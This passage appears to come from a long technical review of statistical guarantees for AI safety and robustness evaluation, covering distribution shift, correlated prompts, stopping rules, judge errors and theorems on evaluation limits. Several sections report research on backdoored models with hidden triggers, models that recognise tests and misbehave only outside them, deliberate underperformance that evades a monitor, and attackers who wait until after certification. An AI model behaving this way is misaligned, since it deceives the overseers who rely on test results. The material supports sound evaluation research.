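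( (1 − ρ²)·√e + √(ρ²(2 − ρ²))·√(1 − e) )²

For e = 0.57%, this gives 2.1% at ρ = 0.05, 4.7% at 0.1 and 12.4% at 0.2. Whether this bound is tighter than the one from total variation depends on the shift. If 5% of customers' messages are of an entirely new kind and the rest are unchanged, H is 0.16 and the bound is 8.8%, compared with 5.6% from total variation. If we know only that H is at most 0.05, total variation could be as high as 7.1 points, which would give a bound of 7.6%, compared with 2.1% from H.

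Choosing the set is the hard part, partly because a set defined by a distance also includes shifts that nobody expects. Consider a classifier that misreads 1% of stop signs and 0.5% of other signs. If stop signs go from 10% to 20% of the images and nothing else changes, its error rate rises from 0.55% to 0.60%. This shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.10, but the bound on the error rate at that distance is 4.6%, because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and that the Hellinger distance is generally hard to estimate from data.

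The numbers that define a set can also be misleading. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) warns that when a bound covers the worst-performing share of a population, a plausible-looking share such as 20% can correspond to an entirely implausible shift. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows if evaluators pick the set's radius by a rule of thumb. Formulas exist for a radius that covers sampling error, but they apply to the distribution the sample came from, not to a later one.

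Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a correct radius can be useless for forecasting rare failures. Two sources of prompts can be almost identical by two common measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, while the one-in-a-million worst prompt is far more dangerous in one of them. The two sources they construct differ in only two prompts per million.

The drawbacks of correcting for a change in deployment depend on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, including one tested on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the exact new proportions raised that share to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

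Reweighting can't help if the requests look the same as before but the right answers have changed. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system declined every request. Such shifts are also hard to detect. At a severity of 2.5%, monitoring detected only 11.3% of them within 2,000 checks.

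When a guarantee's assumption fails, the guaranteed result may or may not still hold. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tests a method that outputs a set of labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. After a switch to a different dataset, the set missed the right label for all 2,000 inputs in each of 12 tests. However, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, which was a clear warning because empty sets should be rare when the assumption holds.

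*CARE* (2026), a method that limits omissions in medical summaries, did much better. The researchers applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, in 20 combinations. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 and reached 15.5% in the other. Violation rates on the original datasets had been well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the effect of the shift.

### Prompts that are not independent

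Suppose evaluators made the 520 prompts from 20 templates, with 26 variants of each. If a model that refuses one variant nearly always refuses the other 25, those 25 add very little. Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if variants of a template are no more alike in their results than other prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m variants per template, the effective number of prompts is

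n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Kaur warns against putting this number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a count of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. If the templates are random draws from a wider population, it gives these bounds for 520 clean answers:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of prompts | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
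|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 149 | 1.2% |
| 0.74 | 27 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Correlations near the bottom of the table do occur. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 for a small model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into many variants. The score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with 10 templates, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

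*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule have a correlation near 0.9. Correcting for this correlation widens the interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error. For templates of equal size, the evaluator computes the average score on each template, takes the standard deviation of these averages and divides it by the square root of the number of templates. This method needs enough templates to show how much they differ. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, intervals from a related method, which resamples whole templates, contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the resampling method failed every time when all 40 tasks came from one repository.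 A test with no failures has a similar problem, because every template has the same average and the standard error is therefore zero.

The correlation then has to be estimated from other data. Qiu used 15 separate questions and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%.

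Evaluators may not know which prompts share a source. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by text similarity and finds dependence in widely used benchmarks. Writing one prompt for each of many templates avoids most of this dependence but takes more work than generating variants.

### Stopping or choosing tests after seeing results

Even independent prompts can give an invalid bound if the results influence how long the test runs. Suppose evaluators want to show that a harm rate is below 1%. They plan to use 299 prompts, but after one failure they extend the test to 473, because one failure in 473 still gives a Clopper-Pearson bound below 1%. After a second failure, they extend it to 628.

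Each of these three checks has an error rate of 5% on its own, but a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of them. If the evaluators keep extending the test in this way, the model will eventually pass.

If the evaluators fix the three checks in advance, they can use a Bonferroni correction, which raises the number of clean prompts needed at the first check from 299 to 408. If they want the option to stop at any time, they need a confidence sequence. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) defines this as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value.

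*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n tests extends on each side of the average by

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

For δ = 5% and 520 tests, this is 12.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary Hoeffding interval. Reducing it to 6.0 points takes about 2,830 tests.

Results can also influence what evaluators test next. A developer might rewrite a guardrail's instructions after seeing which attacks it missed, then check the new version on the same attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* addresses this reuse with a reusable holdout. The search program computes a bound on the training data, and a second program compares it with the bound on hidden data. If the training bound is more cautious, the second program reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise it releases a rounded result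 and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out, so the developer can't fit the instructions to the hidden attacks.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge misses 30% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one. Flags then occur at 0.7 times the true failure rate. If the judge flags none of the 520 answers, the bound on the flag rate is 0.57%, so the bound on the failure rate is 0.57% / 0.7 = 0.82%.

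The three problems compound. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.74, the bound on the flag rate is 6.7%. Accounting for this judge's misses raises it to 9.6%, and a shift of 5 percentage points raises it to 14.6%.

False alarms need a different correction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of answers and use it to estimate two numbers, the share t of failures that the judge flags and the share f of acceptable answers that it flags. A limit α on the failure rate then becomes a limit on the rate of flags:

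f + (t − f)·α

The test compares the judge's flag rate on a large unlabelled set with this limit, minus a margin for uncertainty in all the estimates. The table applies their formula to a limit of 25%, with 10,000 answers labelled by the judge and 100 labelled by people, 25 of them failures. The judge flags 5% of acceptable answers. The last column shows the true failure rate at which a system has about an even chance of passing.

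| Evidence | Share of failures the judge flags | Failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | – | 17.9% |
| Corrected judge | 70% | 17.4% |
| Corrected judge | 90% | 20.3% |
| Judge whose error rates are known exactly | 90% | 24.1% |

The judge that misses 30% of failures is slightly worse than no judge. For the better judge, most of the margin comes from having only 100 human labels. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the oracle gap. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference often did better than their own method. Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's average directly, without modelling the two kinds of error.

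The correction is of little use when failures are rare. With a limit of 1%, t = 70% and f = 5%, the limit on flags is 5.65%, and even a perfect assistant would have 5% of its answers flagged. If people labelled 1,000 harmless answers to measure f, its standard error would be 0.69 points, which is larger than the 0.65-point gap between those two rates. It would be easier to have people read 299 of the assistant's answers and check that none is harmful.

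Feng and colleagues describe their error control as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem includes an extra error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. One of these sample sizes is the number of labelled failures, which may be one or two if failures are rare, and they warn that the approximation may then be poor.

A judge's error rates also depend on what it judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and used a separate judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People agreed that an answer was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%.

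The researchers then took a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack. The four judges did little better than chance on it. On answers to plain harmful requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Changing the cutoff didn't help much, because harmful and harmless answers got similar scores.

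People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. These figures therefore do not mean that the judges are wrong about half of all answers. The labels also measure StrongREJECT's false alarms but not how many harmful answers it missed. The audit does show that false alarms can distort comparisons between attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

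Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In the same audit, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges from seven model families were so correlated that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

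### Letting the judge pass hard cases to people

A judge can also decide only the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to records of agents attempting tasks. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that each attempt succeeded and rejects the record as a failure if that probability is below a threshold. The certificate limits the share of successes among the rejected records. With a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, the judge could do 30% of the work for agents that use tools and 59% for agents that browse the web.

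The certificate limits the wrong kind of error for many safety evaluations, because it covers successes that the judge rejects, not failures that it accepts. A limit of 10% is also loose. If a judge accepted 59% of answers as harmless and 10% of those verdicts were wrong, 5.9% of all answers would be unnoticed failures.

Several agents often attempt the same task, so the records are not independent. On a dataset with 32 tasks and eight attempts at each, the standard certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases at an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error exceeded this limit in 17.5% of the resamples, compared with the guaranteed 5%.

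Their replacement estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. The estimate is approximate, with no proven guarantee for a finite number of tasks, but in simulations the method broke its limit in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. Methods with strict guarantees for clustered data certified nothing on any of the seven datasets.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before a case goes to a person. Its judge checks answers to factual questions. If its confidence is too low, it searches and tries again, then abstains if its confidence is still too low. With errors limited to 20% of its verdicts, one judge settled about 45% of cases on a trivia benchmark without searching.

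The Clopper-Pearson bound behind this limit is valid for a pair of confidence thresholds fixed in advance, but the program searches many pairs for the one that lets the judge settle the most cases. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. If the program tries 1,000 values for each threshold and the judge settles 1,000 calibration cases, the correction lowers the highest acceptable error rate on those cases from about 18% to about 13.5%.

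## Arguments that testing cannot guarantee robustness

Evaluators can often fix a weak test by drawing better samples or using a better judge. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers published theorems meant to show that some weaknesses cannot be fixed this way. The theorems rest on very different premises, and some support narrower conclusions than the researchers draw from them.

### Failures that random tests almost never trigger

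*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on inputs with a hidden feature, the trigger, where it misbehaves. Triggered inputs make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in deployment. L is the gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggered inputs and on other inputs. An evaluator runs m random tests, sees only the model's answers, and estimates its average loss in deployment.

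With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains a trigger. The evaluator then sees the same answers from both models and has to report the same estimate for both, although their true losses in use differ by at least δL. The estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. From this idea, Srivastava proves that the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

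(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 tests and 20% of deployment inputs, the loss gap is 1, and the evaluator runs 10,000 tests. The chance of seeing no trigger is 90.5%, so the expected error is at least about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points if the loss is a failure rate. The true minimum is about twice that. The evaluator's best compromise is to report a failure rate of 9.5% when no trigger appears, which gives an expected error of 9.5 percentage points whichever model is being tested.

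None of this contradicts the Clopper-Pearson bound. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound puts the failure rate on inputs from the test source below 0.03%, and the unsafe model's failure rate on those inputs is below that.

Each premise is open to question, since a real model might not hide its fault so perfectly and could also misbehave on inputs that merely resemble the trigger. Srivastava extends the bound to triggers that change the answers only partly, but still assumes that the models give the same answers on all other inputs. Rare failures on ordinary inputs would not help the evaluator much, though. If the unsafe model also failed on one in a million of them, 10,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing this.

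The gap between testing and use is easier to dispute. If 20% of real messages contain the trigger, a random sample of 21 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. But developers may have no real messages to sample before release, and later users can differ from earlier ones. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then used by someone who lives in a snowy region. However, engineers know about snow and can test for it deliberately, whereas the bound covers only random draws from the test source.

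Srivastava also acknowledges that the theorem concerns worst-case models and does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. An evaluator may have good reason to think a model has no trigger, but that reason can't come from the clean test, because a model with a trigger would pass it too.

### Choosing the inputs or looking inside the model

A red team chooses its inputs based on earlier answers, so the rarity of triggers in a fixed test source doesn't limit its chance of finding one. For this case, Srivastava needs the further premise that the designer of the unsafe model chooses triggers at random, so that every possible input has the same chance ε of being a trigger and earlier answers give no clue about the remaining inputs. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a red team making 10,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

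The random choice also makes triggers rare in use, on average over the ways of choosing them. The bound therefore falls to

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

In the example, this is about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. A clever search may miss such a fault, but the fault does little damage.

Srivastava uses cryptography to create triggers that are common in use but impossible to find. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if a secret function maps π to x. Whoever runs the deployed system has a key that produces a matching π for any x, so they can make every input a trigger. An evaluator without the key would have to find a matching pair by guessing.

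This version assumes that the function is hard to invert and that evaluators can't compute it at all. If they could, they would pick any π, compute x and have a trigger. These assumptions are not enough, because a function can be hard to invert and still turn 0 into 0 under every key, in which case an evaluator could try that pair. Digital signatures would fix this, since people can check a signature without being able to forge one. Even then, the result would describe deliberate sabotage by someone who controls deployment, so it would not apply to the car in the snow.

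With access to the model's internals, an evaluator can estimate how common triggers are without judging any answers. Suppose a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity, flags 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. If it flags 26% of messages from real use, the same correction as for a judge's false alarms puts the share of triggers at 20%. But the evaluator must already know the probe's error rates, and measuring them normally takes examples of triggers.

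The probe also has to run on messages from deployment, and an evaluator who has those messages may not need the probe. For an error of at most 5 points at 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula requires about 61,700 deployment messages with this probe, plus as many test inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator with a reliable judge could get the same error bound at the same confidence by running the model on 738 deployment messages and having the answers judged.

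The proof for the probe also contains an error. It corrects the measured losses for the probe's mistakes, but the correction works for this probe only if half of all inputs are triggers. If 10% of inputs are triggers, and the model fails on all of them and on no other inputs, the formula gives a loss of 0.56 on triggers instead of 1. The error doesn't affect the estimate of how common triggers are.

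### Models and attackers that wait for the test to end

The trigger can be the absence of a test. If a model always recognises tests and misbehaves only outside them, ε is 0 and δ is 1, and the bound for random tests becomes L/4 however many tests the evaluator runs. For this to happen, the model must recognise tests reliably and behave differently when it does. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites work on both points. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported that language models often recognise evaluations, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that this awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

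Singh's own result, from October 2026, concerns an outside attacker who can interfere with a system but waits until evaluators have certified it, so the model itself need not be deceptive. Emissions cheating in cars followed the same pattern, with vehicles meeting the limits under test and exceeding them on the road.

Suppose the system fails with probability p when left alone and v under attack. The evaluators certify an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, and the certificate permits H further uses without inspection. The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

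H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The proof is that, until the certificate is issued, the evaluators observe exactly what they would without an attacker, so they certify the system just as often. With p = 1%, v = 50%, a 95% chance of certification and 1,000 further uses, the attacker causes about 466 extra failures. A stricter test lowers this number only if it also certifies fewer good systems.

Singh tested the idea on a simulated banking assistant that had passed its assessment in all 48 runs. Security violations then occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on and in none of 191 tasks with it off.

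The certificate remains true of the period the evaluators observed. It fails as a forecast only if the attacker can tell when certification happens, keeps access afterwards and faces no further checks. Hiding the time of certification is an unreliable defence, because in Singh's experiments an AI attacker could often infer it from imperfect hints. Removing the attacker's access would work but isn't always possible.

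The remaining option is to keep monitoring the system and withdraw the certificate if failures accumulate. Singh proves that a suitable monitor limits the damage from any attacker, including one who can see the monitor's calculations. With a tolerated failure rate of 10% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bound allows at most 79 failures above the tolerated number in 1,000 uses (7.9% of uses) and at most 916 in 100,000 (0.9%).

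In a live test with 24 tasks per run, monitoring reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run. Much of this reduction came from shutting the system down, which left it completing only about 12 tasks per run on average. Violations per completed task fell less, from 50% to about 31%. The method also assumes that someone sees every failure as it happens, and it offers little protection if a single failure can do irreversible harm.

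### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the taxonomy of attacks described earlier, argues that the problem is a logical one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST publicised it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

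The argument has four steps:

1. Guardrails are a finite set of rules, which a program called the checker applies.
2. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt produces a longer one.
3. For every checker, there is a truth about some blocked prompt that the checker can't verify.
4. Some adversarial prompt therefore gets past the guardrails.

The proof of the third step uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. If the checker accepted a proof of it for any of them, a program could search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This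 program needs a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

Step 4 does not follow from this. The truth that the checker misses concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. By Vassilev's definition, the policy also blocks the prompt in the proof. A filter that blocks every prompt satisfies the first three steps, yet no harmful prompt gets past it. The same is true of a more useful system that accepts only 100 approved questions from a menu.

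A general chatbot has to accept open-ended text, and the ambiguity of language is a good reason to expect failures from any filter. Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The paper also cites a large public competition in which Zou and colleagues (2025) broke AI agents' defences almost every time. This argument rests on experience, however, and Gödel's theorem does not strengthen it.

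Real chatbots also limit the length of a prompt, so they can receive only finitely many. Vassilev offers a separate theorem for this case. If n is large enough, however, the statement about program length is false for every permitted prompt, because a program can contain the prompt it outputs. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although a checker that can't prove a false statement hasn't missed a true one. A long enough list could in principle classify every permitted prompt correctly, and the obstacle is its size.

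An older argument of this type has a sounder mathematical basis. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI, because no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers need to verify only the particular programs they build, and can design those programs to make verification easier. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

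Even if every AI system fails on some prompts, those failures may be rare. Suppose a chatbot fails on every prompt longer than a million characters and on no others. It fails on infinitely many prompts, but if only one prompt in a billion is that long, its failure rate is one in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about false answers. Under certain definitions, every language model gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many inputs, but developers can make the probability of such answers as small as they like if they have enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

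That reply does not help against an attacker who searches for the rare prompt. Security depends on how much effort that search takes. Vassilev's proof does not quantify that effort and, as the paper notes, does not give attackers a method for finding such prompts.

NIST's policy advice is nevertheless sensible. It recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update their guardrails against them, and that organisations prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The long record of broken defences supports this advice better than the theorem does. If the theorem did show that every finite set of guardrails can be broken, this would also apply to each updated set, so the theorem can't show whether updating helps. To find out, developers could measure how much expert time it takes to break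 each version.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, looks for the limit in the evaluator instead. Any observer, human or machine, cannot tell some inputs apart. Mahran sorts all inputs into classes, each made up of inputs that a given observer can't distinguish, and calls this sorting the observer's partition. The observer must reach the same conclusion about every input in a class.

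Suppose an evaluator can tell stop signs from speed-limit signs but can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. A classifier that can read the number could answer as though it couldn't, and the evaluator would have no way to detect this. But a classifier that confuses stop signs with speed-limit signs gives both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong when the evaluator shows it both. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can make at least the distinctions tested, but doesn't rule out that it can make others.

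Mahran makes this precise with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. If every input has an acceptable reply, no test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs a model can distinguish. But the test can't detect concealment. If the evaluator tries every input, a model that can't draw all of the evaluator's distinctions fails even if it is honest, while a more capable model posing as the evaluator's equal passes.

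Mahran claims that no evaluator who sees only a model's answers can catch it exactly imitating a weaker model. Mahran assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, which excludes models that remember earlier tests. The stronger model must also know how the weaker one would answer and be able to compute those answers, but Mahran acknowledges that the theorem shows only that suitable answers exist.

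Evaluators can also get around the theorem by changing the model, which makes it a different system in Mahran's terms. Tice and colleagues (2025) instructed models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. They found that further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability.

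The claim about exact imitation matters less for robustness than it seems to, because a model that imitates a weaker one on every input also does so in use, and causes no failures that the weaker one wouldn't. To cause other failures, it has to depart from the imitation on some input, and the evaluator then has to find that input, as with Srivastava's trigger. Mahran's theorem undermines the claim that a model *cannot* do something, but a robustness guarantee usually needs only the claim that it *does not*. The difference matters if someone might later retrain the model.

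The partition account is stronger when applied to the judge. If a judge can't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, more test prompts won't help. Another judge helps only if it can make a distinction that the existing ones can't. Mahran recommends giving evaluators a source of evidence that the model doesn't control, such as a system log it can't write to. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because the model can shape it. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind GREAT Score), a monitor read both the reasoning and the answers of models that were underperforming on purpose. It approved 2% to 6% of the successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they did.

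### Which kinds of evidence the arguments affect

Srivastava's bound for random tests is an objection only to benchmark scores that people read as forecasts. It does not undermine a statistical guarantee that specifies the source of its inputs and allows for a shift in them. In the example, the shift is about 20 percentage points. Adding it to the 0.03% bound gives an upper limit of about 20.03% on the failure rate in use. The guarantee is correct, because the unsafe model's true rate is 20%, but it is too weak to justify releasing a system.

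An attacker who waits until after the test is a problem for both statistical guarantees and benchmarks, because both use behaviour during the test to predict later behaviour. Singh's monitor provides a new guarantee for the period after the test, but it requires continued observation. The partition account also applies to both kinds of evidence wherever a judge has to recognise failures.

Proofs that cover every input in a set avoid most of these difficulties. They rule out undetected triggers inside the set, and an attacker gains nothing by waiting, provided that the system stays the same and the inputs stay within the set. Only the argument from incompleteness applies to proof itself, and it doesn't invalidate any existing proof. It concerns truths that have no proof, whereas branch and bound can settle every question of the usual kind about a ReLU network, given enough time and exact arithmetic.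 The main constraint is time: if someone built a cryptographic trigger into such a network, a sound verifier would never certify the network on a set that contains the trigger, but it might run for years without finding it.

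## How guarantees compare with benchmark results

If an image classifier is small enough to verify, evaluators can attack it and try to prove it robust on the same test images, then measure the gap between the results. Most use a public standard for the attack.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose the attack they tested their own defence with, including the number and size of its steps, and a poor choice made the defence look stronger than it was. In 2020 Croce and Hein removed most of these choices with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. The fourth makes random changes and needs only the network's outputs, so it can still work when a defence makes the gradient unreliable.

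An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images. If both fool it on the same 400 images, accuracy under attack is 60%. If the two groups don't overlap, it is 20%, even though each attack alone would give 60%.

Croce and colleagues also launched the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests every entry with AutoAttack under the same limits. Their paper, *RobustBench* (2020), cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than almost all the original publications had reported. AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Since developers can tune a defence to resist a fixed attack, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence.

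*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the leaderboard's default limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel is unrealistic, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces. But AutoAttack wasn't designed to evade those detectors, and an attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that fools both it and the classifier. The paper also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, so its results may overstate how robust models are on large photographs.

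### The measured gap

Robust accuracy is guaranteed to lie between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack only if both are measured on the same network, images and perturbation set. Published comparisons don't always meet this condition. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) aimed to narrow the gap between the two measures, but they certify robustness in ℓ2 distance and test it mainly with attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes images with one value changed by 127 steps, which a per-value limit of 8/255 forbids. Changing every value by 8 steps, which that limit allows, moves the image a distance of 1.74, outside the ball. Neither set contains the other, so certified accuracy could even be higher than accuracy under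 attack.

The certificate also has a more basic problem. It requires that the whole network at most double the size of any change, but the theorem proves this only for each block of layers. The doubling can compound from block to block, so ten blocks could make a change 1,024 times larger.

Two experiments described earlier do allow a like-for-like comparison. Ladner and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and Maleki and Adibi used handwritten digits.

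| Network and proof method | Certified accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy, given the failures found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN | 66.0% | 72.6% | 6.6 points |
| Wider CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN | 60.3% | 74.6% | 14.3 points |
| Digit classifier, one slow verifier | 22% | 48% | 26 points |
| Same digit classifier, faster verifier first | 36% | 48% | 12 points |

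The CIFAR-10 gaps are probably smaller than usual because developers trained these networks to be certifiable and the verifier had a generous time limit.

### Loose proofs, weak attacks and special training

Let A be accuracy under attack, R robust accuracy and C certified accuracy. On any one network, the gap has two parts:

A − C = (A − R) + (R − C)

A − R is the share of images on which the attack missed a failure. R − C is the share on which the classifier is robust but the verifier found no proof. For the digit classifier, adding a faster verifier raised C by 14 points without changing the network, so at least 14 points of the original 26-point gap between A and C came from the proof method. The other 12 could come from failures the attack missed, robust images the verifier could not prove, or both.

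The 2026 verification competition allows a fuller estimate. SuperSimple, the entry that tries only an attack and linear bounds, left 1,822 of the 3,373 regular problems unsettled. The results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, show roughly why:

- About 1,438 (79%) were true properties that SuperSimple's bounds were too loose to prove.
- About 175 (10%) were false properties whose counterexamples its attack missed.
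- The winner could not settle the other 209 (11%) either.

Loose proofs therefore explain far more of this gap than weak attacks do, although the choice of benchmarks exaggerates the difference somewhat.

Training a network to be certifiable changes the network itself, so its cost shows up only when evaluators compare different networks. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, describe the usual method for interval bounds, which minimises

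(1 − λ) × (ordinary loss) + λ × (loss at the interval bounds)

A larger λ makes proofs easier to find but gives less weight to ordinary accuracy. It also penalises networks that are robust but hard to bound, such as the small network used earlier to explain interval bounds. That network's output stays positive for all changes of up to 0.3, but its interval lower bound is −0.2, so this training would push it towards a different function.

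Meymani and Razavi-Far also cite a 2025 comparison by Schumacher and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained network outperformed one designed for certification. The comparison used gradient-based attacks, which adversarial training prepares a network for.

Smoothing has a similar cost, since the noise that allows larger certified radii also lowers accuracy.

### Why benchmark scores change

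Robustness figures for image classifiers have repeatedly fallen when someone applied a stronger attack. Language-model scores can change even without an attack, and developers base important decisions on them. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a certain set of tests. The guide warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" and that researchers have repeatedly found evaluations easy to game.

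According to Anthropic, a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This includes responses to innocent requests with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that the model gives safe dosing advice.

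Small changes to the questions can also change a score. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems that a model had solved and changed only the numbers. Their program extracts the calculation behind each problem, picks new values and recomputes the answer. On GSM8K, a widely used set of 8,500 problems, the accuracy of three open-weight models fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of simpler problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

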